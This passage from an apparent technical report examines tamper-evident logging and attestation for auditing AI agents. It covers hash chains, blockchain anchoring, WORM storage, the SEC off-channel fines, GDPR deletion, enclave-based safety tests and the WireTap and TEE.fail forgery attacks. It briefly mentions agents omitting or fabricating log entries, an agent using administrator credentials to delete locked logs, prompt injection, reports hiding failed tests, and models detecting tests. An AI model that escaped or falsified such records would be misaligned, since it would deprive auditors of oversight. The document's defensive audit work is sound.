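A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, so no single company can rewrite it. An operator can "anchor" a log by storing its latest root on the blockchain. The log's contents stay private because the root is a 32-byte hash.

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation needed for each of 100 anchor transactions on a test network, then used the result to estimate the cost for a log of 100,000 entries written at one per second. Ethereum is a large public blockchain, and a layer-2 network is a cheaper blockchain that settles its records on Ethereum in batches.

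| Entries per anchor | Time between anchors | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a layer-2 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $688.50 | $0.23 |

These cost estimates combine measured computation with assumed prices. The layer-2 figures are 3,000 times lower because the assumed fee is 3,000 times lower, so real costs could differ a great deal. The cost depends on the number of anchors and hardly at all on the number of entries. At the assumed fees, a company that anchors once an hour would pay about $165 a day on Ethereum and about five cents on the layer-2 network.

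They rate the cost per event of timestamps and transparency logs as "low" and that of a blockchain as "medium", but did not build and compare the alternatives. Their case for a blockchain is that two organisations in a dispute can use it without having agreed in advance whom to trust. This advantage is limited, because the parties still have to know which account on the blockchain belongs to the log. Otherwise, the operator could anchor a second version from another account. The parties also need a way to get the log entries, because the hash is useless without them.

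An auditor and a company usually have a contract, which can name a witness. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that in that case a timestamping authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. A blockchain makes more sense when, for example, one company's agent gives a task to another company's agent and the companies later disagree about who authorised it.

### Two systems for AI logs

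AuditWeave and the Agent Flight Recorder both use these methods, and together they give a fair idea of the overhead of AI logging in 2026.

Nakrani wrote AuditWeave for reviewers who want to know how an AI-assisted decision came about. Its log has six kinds of entry: source documents, retrievals, data transformations, model outputs, decisions and human sign-offs. Each entry links to those it depends on, so a reviewer can trace a conclusion about quarterly revenue back to the ledger behind it. The log can hold a hash of a confidential document instead of the document itself.

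Recording an entry in the protected log takes 22 microseconds (millionths of a second), 93 times longer than the 0.24 microseconds it takes to add one to an unprotected list in memory, but a call to a language model usually takes thousands of times longer than either. Checking a chain of 100,000 entries takes 1.2 seconds.

Nakrani also ran 2,000 random tampering trials, 500 each of editing, reordering, deleting and inserting entries, and AuditWeave detected every one. Nakrani acknowledges that this result follows from how a hash chain is built, so the trials confirm only that the code works. They did not include attacks that recompute the chain, which AuditWeave cannot detect without an outside checkpoint. It is puzzling that AuditWeave detected every deletion, because removing the last entry leaves a shorter chain that still verifies. Presumably the trials never deleted the last entry, or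 the checking software was given the log's expected length.

A perfect score does not measure whether the entries were true when the software wrote them. Nakrani assumes that they were. In an experiment that Zhao cites, an agent's harness kept a hash-chained log about itself, and the chain flagged none of 28 omissions and fabrications.

The Flight Recorder is more elaborate. Each entry records the action the model proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, what ran and what changed as a result. It also identifies the documents the agent had read, the versions of its code, and any other agent that had delegated the task. The design omits the model's written reasoning, partly because providers may forbid customers to log it. An auditor would therefore need another source to find out whether a model suspected it was being tested.

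All entries use a strict format in which the same content always produces the same bytes. In ordinary formats, two programs can write the same fields in a different order, or the same number in different ways, so the hashes would differ even if nobody had tampered with the entry.

The system groups every 100 entries into a Merkle tree, includes the previous group's root in the new one, and anchors the result. In the simulated workload, a typical entry took 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for an ordinary log. Every hundredth entry took around 30 milliseconds because the software had to build the tree and sign a transaction. A production system could do that work in the background.

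Much of the practical benefit came from organising records into fields. In one simulated attack, a malicious instruction in a document led the agent to take a harmful action. A text search of the ordinary log for the relevant safety check returned 79 matches, only one of which was correct. A search by field returned only the correct match. An operator could get this benefit without hashes or any other cryptography.

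Both evaluations are weakened because the designers wrote the attacks. The Flight Recorder's tampering tests also used an artificial log, and its only real data were 38 actions by a coding agent, which the researchers used to check the timing. Nobody has yet published a test in which an independent team with an operator's full powers tries to falsify such a log. The components are old and well understood, so I expect surprises mainly in how companies install them and look after the keys.

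### When an entry is safely stored

A hash chain can't protect an entry that never reaches storage. Programs normally hand data to the operating system, which may hold it in memory before writing it to disk. If the machine crashes in that interval, the record is lost, even though the agent may already have acted.

Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured how much waiting for the disk slows a prototype that checks each request to an AI system against a policy, records the decision and returns a signed receipt. In a typical configuration, waiting reduced the prototype's throughput from about 27,193 requests a second to about 242 and raised the median delay from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds.

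Waiting 16 milliseconds for the disk might slow a busy chatbot too much, although software can reduce the total wait by writing several entries at once. The delay matters little for an agent that is about to send money or delete a database. An operator could reasonably require the wait only before actions that are hard to reverse.

Beshane's receipts record whether the entry was safely on disk when the system replied. A customer who keeps a receipt can later demand the matching entry, so removing that entry is risky for the operator. Beshane had published an earlier version of the system whose released code did not reproduce its performance claims, and rebuilt it so that tests support each claim.

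An intruder can exploit the same delay. Mishra and Sekar, in *Sealing the Window*, tried available attacks on three recent Linux flaws that give an intruder full control of a machine. All finished within 15 milliseconds. One of the better logging systems left entries exposed in memory for close to 100 milliseconds, long enough for the intruder to erase the evidence of the break-in. Their system, WinSeal, sends entries to a remote server within 10 milliseconds. It slowed demanding test programs by 9.5%, or by 15% with a MAC for every entry. A brief network failure prolongs the exposure, but the MACs still reveal that someone has removed entries.

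A log under heavy use can lose records even without an intruder. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, found that a log silently lost 9.66% of its records when two programs wrote to it at once, and 31.32% with eight. Verification doesn't detect the loss if a record disappears before the software adds it to the chain, because the surviving entries still verify. The Flight Recorder and Beshane's prototype pass all entries through a single writer, which keeps the entries in order but limits how fast they can be logged.

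In some older schemes with changing keys, one missing record made it impossible to check any later ones. WinSeal derives each key from the entry's number, so the auditor can see the gap and still check the records after it. Researchers are still working on making these logs faster, and *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) presents NITRO, a system designed to keep up under high load.

### Deleting personal data

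A log that exposes every deletion causes problems when the law requires data to be deleted. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand that companies erase their personal data, with exceptions that include data a company has a legal duty to keep. The AI Act will create one such duty by requiring operators to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. The conflict arises mainly after these duties end. By then, an agent's log may contain thousands of names, messages and medical details, and removing one entry breaks the chain.

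The usual way to allow deletion is to keep personal data out of the chain. The log holds a hash of each message, and the operator keeps the messages in a separate store and can delete them there. The chain still verifies after a deletion because the hash remains in the log. *Mandato* does this for sensitive values in an agent's requests, and Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging hashes and redacted summaries that point to more tightly controlled records.

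Beshane notes that a hash can still reveal values that are easy to guess. A century has only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, so a laptop can hash them all in less than a second and look for the match. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random number to the data before hashing, and deleting that number along with the data.

Another way to erase data is to encrypt each entry's contents and later destroy the key. The Flight Recorder derives a separate key for each entry from a key for its group, usually of 100 entries, and derives the group keys from one master secret. This lets the operator unlock three entries out of a thousand for an audit without revealing the rest, but it makes erasure harder. The operator can re-derive a destroyed entry key while its group key exists, and a destroyed group key while the master secret exists. To erase one person's data permanently, the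 operator has to replace the group keys and master secret that protect it and re-encrypt everything that should be kept.

Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this satisfies the GDPR. Whether it does depends partly on what stays readable, such as the time of each action and the tool the agent used, and on whether anyone could link those details to a person. Mistakes are hardest to correct on a blockchain, because nobody can remove personal data from it later.

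An operator could also use privacy as an excuse, deleting the contents of an embarrassing entry and saying that a customer had asked for it. Crosby and Wallach's system allows deletion under an agreed rule, for example that entries expire after two years, and lets the operator prove that it has deleted nothing else. Individual requests don't fit such a rule as neatly, so for each of these deletions the operator should add a new entry that identifies the deleted one, the request and the person who approved it. The auditor can then compare the deletions with the requests and ask some of the customers whether they made those requests.

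## Write-once storage and the messages that never reached it

A hash chain can reveal that somebody deleted a log entry, but it can't restore the entry. Write-once storage, or WORM (write once, read many), is meant to prevent the deletion. American brokerage firms have used it since the 1990s because a federal rule made it a condition of keeping records electronically. In the 2020s regulators fined dozens of these firms, mostly because staff had done business on personal phones and the messages never reached the firms' archives.

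### From burned discs to retention locks

On a recordable optical disc, a laser burns permanent marks into a layer of dye. Someone can still destroy the disc or replace it with a new one that has different contents.

Most firms now use ordinary drives with software that refuses to delete a file before a set date. Amazon's S3 cloud storage has a feature of this kind called Object Lock, which works as follows:

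1. The customer uploads a file with a date until which the storage must retain it.
2. If someone uploads another file under the same name, the storage keeps both as separate versions.
3. An ordinary request to delete the file only hides it. The locked version is still there.
4. A request to delete the locked version itself fails until the date has passed, unless the person making it has the power to override the lock.

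Who has that power depends on the type of lock.

| Type of protection | Who can get round it early |
|---|---|
| Optical disc | Anyone who can destroy or replace the disc |
| Object Lock, governance mode | Any user with a special bypass permission, which the customer's own administrators can grant |
| Object Lock, compliance mode | No user, not even the account's owner, though closing the whole account deletes the files |
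| Object Lock, legal hold (a lock with no end date) | Any user with permission to lift the hold |

An AI company that keeps its agent logs in governance mode can truthfully say that they are locked, but its administrators can still delete them, and so can an agent that obtains an administrator's credentials. The auditor should therefore ask which mode the company uses, when each lock expires, and who can bypass it. Even compliance mode relies on the cloud provider, which controls the machines.

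A lock also protects only the stored copy. An auditor who receives a downloaded log can't tell from the file alone whether it matches the locked version, but a hash can show whether it does. An operator can combine the two methods by putting its log's checkpoints into compliance-mode storage, where it can't replace them before the lock expires. The auditor still has to know which account to look in, as with a blockchain.

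### What brokers must keep

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves) to keep daily trade records and ledgers for six years, and order tickets and business communications for three. The records must be easily accessible for the first two years.

In 1997 the SEC began to let firms keep these records electronically. It had optical discs in mind, and it required storage that was "non-rewriteable, non-erasable" (SEC, 1997). It later read those words more loosely. In 2003 it accepted ordinary drives protected by a combination of hardware and software, and in 2019 it accepted software alone, according to its 2022 amendment of the rule (SEC, 2022).

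Rule 17a-4 is much stricter than Article 12 of the EU AI Act, but its completeness requirement is narrow. A firm's system must automatically verify "the completeness and accuracy of the processes for storing and retaining records". The SEC says this is meant to ensure that the system fully captures each original record when someone adds it. The check therefore can't detect messages that nobody added.

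### The audit-trail alternative

The 2022 amendment also allows firms to keep records in an editable system if they can recreate the original of any changed or deleted record from its audit trail. The trail must include every change and deletion, its date and time, and, where applicable, who made it.

The main argument for the change was that hardly anyone used the locked copies. Brokers ran their businesses on systems they updated constantly, and copied records into separate WORM systems only to satisfy the rule. LPL Financial, a brokerage, told the SEC that its WORM system was expensive and had no other purpose. Fidelity, an investment company, said WORM records were hard to search, so examiners usually asked for data from the ordinary systems. The SEC confirmed that its staff seldom request the WORM copy unless they suspect someone has altered a record.

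That exception is also the best argument for keeping WORM. A locked copy is valuable in the rare case where someone has tampered with the working system. An audit trail is weakest in that case, because an administrator who controls both the records and the trail may be able to change both. The SEC said it designed the two options to give the same level of protection, but the audit trail seems to give less unless the firm also protects the trail itself, for example by locking it or sending its hashes to an outsider.

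Several industry groups thought the amendment was still too strict. They wanted the SEC to copy the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives and since 2017 has asked firms only for "appropriate systems and controls" to keep records authentic and reliable. The SEC refused because its own rule requires a result that an examiner can test by picking an edited record and asking the firm to produce the original. Under the CFTC's wording, the examiner and the firm could argue about what counts as appropriate.

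The SEC made two concessions that matter for AI agents. After a commenter pointed out that automated processes often make changes, the SEC wrote the final rule to require the time of automated actions but a person's identity only "if applicable". A compliant trail might therefore show when a record changed but not which agent changed it or who had instructed the agent. The SEC also limited the trail to final records. A broker must be able to recreate its official record of the day's trades, but not each version that existed while the trades were coming in. An AI auditor often needs the earlier versions, because an agent's final report may leave out a failed test that a draft mentioned.

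### Access without the firm's help

A preserved record is of little use to a regulator if the firm won't hand it over. Before 2022, a broker that kept its records only in electronic form had to hire an outside party with its own access to them. That party promised in writing to give regulators the records on request, and to provide access if the firm failed to do so, according to *Exchange Act Rule 17a-4 Amendments* (2022) from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body.

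Firms may now have a senior executive make the promise instead. The executive must be able to access the records independently, directly or through a specialist on their staff, and can name up to two employees as stand-ins. This is cheaper and keeps confidential data inside the firm, but it gives the regulator less protection, because if a firm decides to obstruct an investigation, its executive may do so too.

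Anyone who holds records for a broker normally has to promise to give the regulator true and complete copies. Cloud providers said they couldn't do this because the broker controlled the recordkeeping system and the access to it. Since 2022 they have been able to promise instead to do what they can to help regulators reach and download the records, and not to get in the way. They can use this weaker promise only if the broker can open its records without the provider's help, for instance without asking the provider to decrypt them first.

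The SEC gives the example of a broker that has failed financially and no longer has enough staff to answer requests. An AI company could also collapse during an audit, or stop cooperating. A contract that gives the auditor a read-only account with the cloud provider would cover both cases better than a promise from the company's executive.

### Business on personal phones

From at least January 2018 to November 2020, employees of JPMorgan's brokerage arm often discussed securities business in text messages, on WhatsApp and in personal email. The firm kept none of these messages. According to the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures and Agrees to Pay $125 Million* (2021), the firm admitted that the practice was firm-wide and that employees did not hide it within the firm. Managing directors and other senior supervisors, who were responsible for enforcing the firm's policy,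 did it too.

JPMorgan answered subpoenas in numerous investigations, often without searching employees' personal devices. The SEC did not accuse the firm of altering anything in its official archive. Investigators received genuine records but could not tell from them what was missing. The firm acknowledged that the SEC got some evidence late and never got other evidence.

JPMorgan paid the SEC $125 million, and the CFTC (2021) fined it another $75 million the same day. The SEC then investigated other firms. In September 2022, 16 of them agreed to pay the SEC more than $1.1 billion, and the CFTC announced $710 million in penalties. Another 26 firms agreed to pay the SEC more than $390 million in August 2024, and 12 more settled for about $63 million in January 2025. Including several smaller rounds, the SEC's penalties came to more than $2.2 billion, according to FindKnowDo's *SIFMA Calls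 on SEC to Amend Communications and Record Retention Rules*.

In the 2022 round, the firms collected messages from the personal phones of a sample of their bankers and traders. This was a test for completeness, and such samples don't have to be large. If one employee in ten does business on a personal phone, a random sample of 30 employees has a 96% chance of including at least one who does. The test will still miss anyone who has deleted the messages or set them to disappear.

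### Did the fines punish the unavoidable?

The brokerage industry's main trade association, SIFMA, objects that the SEC applied strict liability, so that a firm was at fault for every lost message however hard it had tried to prevent the loss. No firm can read what thousands of employees type on their own phones. The rule is also vague about which messages it covers, and a text that says "running late for the client" may or may not be included. It applies to communications relating to a firm's "business as such", a phrase that has been in the rule since 1961 without a definition, according to Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking*.

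The president of the Investment Company Institute, which represents funds, calls the penalties imposed on asset managers "vastly disproportionate" in *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026). Two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, also urged the agency in September 2024 to reconsider its approach.

In the JPMorgan case, the SEC replied that the lost messages had hindered several of its investigations. It is also hard to call the lapses there unavoidable, since the supervisors were breaking the policy themselves. The SEC did give some credit for good faith in September 2024, when it imposed no fine on Qatalyst Partners, an investment bank that had reported and corrected its own violations.

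The objection is stronger against the size of the fines than against fining firms at all. The settlements penalised firms for missing records and did not establish that the messages contained evidence of wrongdoing, so nobody can say whether $2.2 billion was proportionate to the harm. But if a regulator fined firms only when it could prove what a lost message said, it would almost never fine anyone, and firms would have little reason to keep awkward messages.

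The SEC has since lost records of its own. According to Smarsh's *Regulatory Update*, an automated policy that the agency's staff did not fully understand erased nearly a year of text messages from the government phone of Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC during most of the crackdown. Smarsh sells archiving software, so it benefits from stories like this. The episode supports the industry's point that records can disappear without bad intent, but it also shows that an organisation may not know what its own deletion settings do.

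### What regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

The firms that settled in January 2025 got easier terms than those that settled earlier. Cook and Ruppert, both FINRA executives, explain the difference from FINRA's perspective in *SEC Off-Channel Communications Settlements*. Between 2021 and 2024, 77 FINRA members settled on terms that required them to hire an independent consultant and report to the SEC whenever they disciplined an employee over off-channel messages. The settlements also disqualified them from FINRA membership unless they applied to stay and accepted a plan of closer supervision. The January 2025 firms generally avoided all of these consequences.

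Some of the earlier firms asked the SEC for the same treatment, and the SEC refused. FINRA then said it would cut back its supervision plans so that firms mainly had to show they had done what the SEC ordered. One of its reasons was fairness, since the violations were very similar.

FINRA is still bringing cases, increasingly against individuals. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that FINRA fined and suspended a former Wells Fargo Advisors broker in October 2025 for sending off-channel messages and deleting the evidence. In 2026 it barred another person from working for any member firm.

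The rules may become narrower. The SEC's 2026 agenda scheduled two recordkeeping proposals for October, one of which would clarify or remove the "business as such" test, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026). The law firm K&L Gates expects the SEC to define which electronic communications investment advisers must keep, instead of settling the question through fines (K&L Gates' *The SEC's New Rulemaking Agenda* (2026)). A clearer definition would help honest firms. SIFMA also wants to abolish the promise that cloud providers make to the SEC, which would remove one of the few ways to get the records without going through the broker.

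### Are prompts and AI meeting notes records?

Neither the SEC nor FINRA has clearly decided whether brokers must keep the prompts their staff type into an AI system and the answers they get. Diamond and Sheridan find good arguments on both sides in *AI Prompts and Responses*. A prompt may be a software command, like a formula typed into a spreadsheet, or it may work more like an internal memo. A request to tidy up a paragraph looks like a command, but an investigator would want to read a banker's question about which clients would be easiest to persuade to buy a risky fund.

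At an industry panel described in Smarsh's *FINRA Updates*, FINRA said that its lawyers had asked the SEC about AI output. In the meantime, FINRA expects firms to work out whether documents such as client summaries and internal memos fall under the existing rules. Notes that an AI assistant takes in a client meeting raise the same question. Brokers don't generally have to record their conversations, but if an assistant writes a summary and emails it round the office, the summary may count as a business communication, which the firm would have to keep for three years.

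FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, warns that using generative AI can trigger recordkeeping rules. It suggests that firms consider storing logs of prompts and outputs, but does not require it. According to PYMNTS's *FINRA Flags Gaps in Oversight as Gen AI Expands Across Financial Operations*, some firms could not clearly tell FINRA whether they were keeping prompts and responses, and several had relied on their vendors' assurances.

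Diamond and Sheridan advise cautious firms to restrict staff to approved AI platforms that preserve both prompts and outputs. This is sensible, but JPMorgan also had a policy on approved channels. An employee with a chatbot on a personal phone can bypass an AI policy as easily as a messaging policy.

### Locked archives of agent logs

An AI agent's archive has the same gap. If the firm in Zhao's email case had copied its agent's log into compliance-mode storage every hour, the log would still have lacked the fourth email that the gateway delivered. If the agent did send that email, the lock would have preserved an incomplete log. A lock also would not have saved the records that Jing's test log silently lost, because they disappeared before they could be locked.

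People can also run an agent outside the logged path. An engineer in a hurry might start the production agent from a laptop with a personal access key, or switch off logging to track down a fault and forget to switch it on again. The engineer need not be trying to hide anything, just as most of JPMorgan's bankers were probably only using the app their clients used.

An auditor who receives a locked archive should therefore ask which systems send records to it, and get a list of every access key, machine and account that can run the agent. The auditor can then pick some of these at random, including a few engineers' laptops, and check whether their activity appears in the archive. Asking the company to confirm that its archive is complete is a poor substitute, since JPMorgan answered subpoenas for years without searching employees' phones.

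## Hardware and software attestation

An auditor can't tell from a locked archive of agent logs which software wrote them. A harness that leaves every failed action out of its log can still sign the log and lock it away. Attestation is a signed statement, usually from a chip, of what software a machine was running, and it lets an auditor trace a record to a known program.

### One attestation, step by step

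The chip holds a short value in a register that software can add to but can't overwrite. The register starts at zero when the machine is switched on. Each piece of software then measures the next one before starting it, which means that it computes the next program's hash and passes it to the chip. The chip updates the register:

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

This is a hash chain with programs in place of log entries. Suppose three programs start in turn, with measurements 20, 41 and 7, and the chain uses the earlier toy hash, which uses the remainder after division by 97.

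| Program | Measurement | Calculation | Register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 20 | 31 × 0 + 20 = 20 | 20 |
| Operating system | 41 | 31 × 20 + 41 = 661 | 79 |
| Logging program | 7 | 31 × 79 + 7 = 2,456 | 31 |

If someone alters the operating system so that its measurement becomes 42, the register ends at 62 instead of 31. The altered system can't hide the change, because the firmware measured it before it ran. Someone who edits a log file can recompute its chain, but this register returns to zero only when the machine restarts and the measurements begin again. The auditor has to trust the first code that runs, which the chip maker builds in, because nothing measures it.

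To use the register, the auditor and the machine go through five steps:

1. The auditor sends the machine a random number.
2. The chip signs the register's value together with that number.
3. The auditor checks the signature through a series of certificates that ends with the chip maker. This shows that a genuine chip signed.
4. The auditor compares the value with the one that the approved software should produce.
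5. The auditor checks that the random number is the one just sent. Otherwise the company could replay an attestation that it saved last month, when the machine ran different software.

### Tying a log to the program that wrote it

The attestation identifies the software but not the records it wrote. A signing key can link the two. When the logging program starts, it generates a new key pair, keeps the private key in its own memory, and has the chip include the public key in the signed statement. An auditor who accepts the statement knows that a program with this measurement created the key, so any log entry with a valid signature from that key can be traced to that program.

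The firm in Zhao's email case couldn't rewrite and re-sign its agent's log if only the attested program had the key and signed only its own entries. Somebody has to read the program's code to check that it doesn't sign whatever text an administrator gives it, since that would let the firm get a rewritten log signed.

Even with attestation, the firm could restart the machine, obtain a new key and begin a second log, and the attestations for both logs would be genuine. Exposing this fork still requires checkpoints held by an outside witness.

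### Enclaves and GPUs

Measured start-up shows what a machine loaded, but it doesn't stop someone with full control of the operating system from reading the key or altering the program later. A trusted execution environment (TEE), often called an enclave, is an isolated area of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Intel's older SGX protects a single program. Its newer TDX, like AMD's SEV-SNP, protects a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system.

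Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection must cover them too. Recent NVIDIA GPUs encrypt their traffic with the main processor and produce their own attestations. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov et al., 2026) describes how an auditor can check these attestations. The GPU creates its signing key at start-up, and an identity key embedded in the device certifies it. The auditor's software checks with NVIDIA whether any of the certificates have been revoked, downloads a list of reference measurements for the GPU's driver and firmware versions, and compares each reported measurement with the list.

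Many companies run their programs through Kubernetes, software that manages large numbers of machines, and a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a protected virtual machine. The attestation still matches because the machine started with the right software. One remedy is to release decryption keys only to the attested application and to disable the functions that copy its memory. In an AI audit, the administrator usually works for the company under audit, so the auditor should ask who can log in after the attestation.

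### Safety tests inside an enclave

An AI company doesn't want to give its model to an auditor, and the auditor doesn't want to give the company the test questions, which it could train the model to answer. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose that both parties send their secrets to an enclave that neither controls:

1. The enclave starts from published software, generates a key pair and attests to both the software and the public key.
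2. The company encrypts its model for the enclave, and the auditor does the same with the test program and questions.
3. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox and produces a single overall score.
4. It publishes an attestation that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions.

| Party | Sees | Doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Its own model, the score | The test program and questions |
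| Auditor | The test program and questions, the score | The model's weights |
| Regulator | The test program and questions, the score | The model's weights |
| Customers | Hashes and the score | The weights, program and questions |

Customers can later use the model in another enclave, which attests that each answer came from the model that received the score. This would let customers tell when a developer has advertised a score from a different version of the model, as Meta did with Llama 4 Maverick.

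Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology. It ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered multiple-choice questions, summaries and toxic conversations. The enclaves had no GPU and little memory, so the prototype used a version of the model compressed to 4-bit numbers.

The enclave produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) a second, compared with 202 for the full-precision model on a GPU. A test that generates 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU. The paper gives the extra cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. At the paper's prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, a ratio of about 48. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves with GPUs to reduce the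 ratio to as little as five, and later measurements suggest it could be much lower.

An attestation that a compressed model came from the full model doesn't show that the two behave alike. The design includes this attestation so that customers will accept a test of the compressed model as an approximation. In the prototype, the compressed model answered 51.4% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full model, though part of this difference came from a shorter context. An auditor who tests a compressed model should also do at least some testing on the model that customers will use.

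The public also has to trust that the test is good, because it sees only a hash of the questions. Running the test in an enclave doesn't make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested.

### Attesting how a model was made

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends attestation to a model's history. Its system can attest that a company prepared a dataset in a certain way, trained or fine-tuned a model on it, compressed the model, tested it, or used it to answer a prompt. For each operation, a protected virtual machine hashes the inputs, does the work, hashes the outputs, and puts all the hashes and the requester's challenge into a signed attestation.

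Training data are often too big for the protected memory, so they stay on an ordinary disk, where the operator could change a record after the system has measured it. The system therefore has to measure each record as it reads it. But training programs read records in random order, and an ordinary hash chain would give a different result for each order.

PAL\*M uses a multiset hash, which multiplies the records' hashes together and keeps the remainder after division by a large prime. If three records have the hashes 3, 5 and 7 and the prime is 97, the product is 105 and the remainder is 8, whatever the order. If somebody replaces the second record with one whose hash is 6, the product becomes 126 and the remainder 29. PAL\*M's actual prime is 2,048 bits long. PAL\*M also hashes each record together with its position in the dataset, so the operator can't secretly answer a request for record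 812 with record 90.

Chantasantitam and colleagues tested the system with Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. They report overheads below 11% for common operations, though their own tables go up to 11.4%. The percentages are also shares of the total time, which makes them look smaller than the increase over an unattested run. Measured as increases, the results look like this:

| Operation | Extra time for attestation |
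|---|---|
| Fine-tuning three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters | About 2% or less |
| Training GPT-2, a small older model, on data kept on disk | 6% |
| 50 prompts in chat sessions, Llama 3.1 8B | 13% |
| Preparing a text dataset kept on disk | 60% |
| Attesting single prompts, Llama 3.1 8B | 198% |

The single prompts took nearly three times as long because the system spent about 27 seconds on measurement, most of it presumably on hashing 15 GB of model weights. Measurement took only a second longer for 50 prompts. These figures exclude the overhead of the protected environment itself, since the comparison runs used it too.

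An auditor can link attestations by comparing hashes. If one attestation ties a dataset to a fine-tuned model and another ties a model to an answer, the hashes show whether both refer to the same model. If a company secretly trained the model further, its hash would change and the second attestation would no longer match the first. The auditor still needs someone trustworthy to say which hash belongs to the approved dataset.

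### The cost on current GPUs

Published estimates of how much GPU protection slows AI models vary widely. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) found a throughput loss of 4–8% on H100 GPUs. Schambach and colleagues measured a loss of 35–63% for an 8-billion-parameter model on the newer H200, with the smallest loss when the GPU handled many requests at once. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a loss of about 1–3% on the B200 with well-configured software and 30–40% with standard software.

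Asad and Grunseid traced most of the difference to the commands that the main processor sends to the GPU. Encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each command, and their imitation of a small language model sent 181 commands for every step of text generation. When these were sent separately, a protected step took 2.41 times as long as an unprotected one. Bundling them into a single command reduced the ratio to 1.04. This per-command delay may also explain much of the H200 result, since a fixed delay matters more when a small model finishes each step quickly.

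The protection slowed training on eight GPUs by 10–13%, because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted data. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low overhead figures, but their method was sound: they ran each test twice on the same machine, changing only whether the protection was on. They didn't measure the attestation itself or the time a protected machine takes to start.

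With suitable software, then, cost is no longer a strong reason for an AI company to refuse an audit inside an enclave.

### Whether the measured code is the right code

An attested program can process false inputs correctly, much as Sapa's stretching machine did when technicians gave it badly cut samples. An attested logger can't record an action the agent takes through another program.

The auditor must also know what the measured code does. A measurement is a string of characters, and the auditor can learn what the code does from it only if someone has read the source code, built the program, and obtained the same measurement. Schnabl and colleagues publish their build instructions so that anyone can do this.

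Commercial cloud services often don't give auditors enough information to confirm what a machine's underlying software does. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an Ethereum Research forum post whose author works for a company that uses TEEs, assesses the main cloud providers. Google publishes the start-up firmware for its protected machines and signs the measurements, but it doesn't publish the source code. An auditor can confirm that a machine runs the firmware Google intended, but would have to reverse-engineer the firmware to learn what it does. On Microsoft's Azure, Intel's measurement covers a layer of Microsoft software beneath the customer's operating system. Microsoft has published that layer's source code, but outsiders can't confirm that the running version matches it.

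Developers can sign model files using software alone. They hash each file, sign the list of hashes, and publish it with the model, so that anyone who downloads the files can check that nobody has changed them since. The signature doesn't show which model a company has loaded on its servers, but when an enclave attests to a model's hash, the auditor can identify the model by comparing that hash with the signed ones.

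### Forged attestations

In autumn 2025, researchers published two physical attacks on TEEs, called WireTap and TEE.fail. They used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys that Intel's attestations depend on. Anyone with such a key can sign an attestation for software that isn't running.

WireTap, disclosed on 30 September, affected SGX. *TEE.fail*, disclosed on 28 October, extended the attack to TDX and current servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted the keys from a machine with Intel's highest trust rating. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU programs without any protection, by presenting an attestation from a different computer. On AMD's latest chips, they extracted a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine. TEE users could previously argue that such attacks were practical only in a laboratory, because earlier research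 had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000.

The attacks require physical access to the machine. A bank that rents protected machines from a large cloud provider can reasonably rely on the provider's guards and cameras to keep attackers out. But when an audited company runs its own data centre, the guards work for that company. It could extract the key from one server and use it to sign false attestations. These would pass the auditor's checks, because the signature would be valid, the measurement would match and the random number would be fresh.

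Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. Intel can't fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update, and AMD planned no firmware changes. The reply is fair, because both companies had already said that TEEs don't fully protect against someone with physical access. But many users adopted TEEs so that they wouldn't have to trust whoever ran the machine, and an auditor who uses one for that reason is relying on protection that the makers don't offer.

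Most responses since then have tried to establish where a machine is and who controls it:

- Some users accept attestations only from particular processors that they know to be in a secure place.
- Amazon and Microsoft include their own signature in attestations from their clouds, which shows that the machine is in their custody. The forum post found that Google did not do this for its ordinary protected machines in the first half of 2026, though it was reportedly working on it.
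- Intel has designed a Platform Ownership Endorsement, with which the operator of a machine signs a statement that it controls that machine. The tools to use it had not shipped when the post appeared.
- Under a project called Proof of Cloud, human witnesses confirm that specific hardware is under a specific provider's control. Its planned automatic checks were not yet running.

These measures help a customer who trusts the cloud provider and wants to rule out forgery by outsiders. They do little for an auditor if the custodian is the audited company, since its signature would confirm only that it had the opportunity to forge. An audit meant to rule out deception by the company, such as one at the highest of Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels, can't rely on attestations from the company's own machines.

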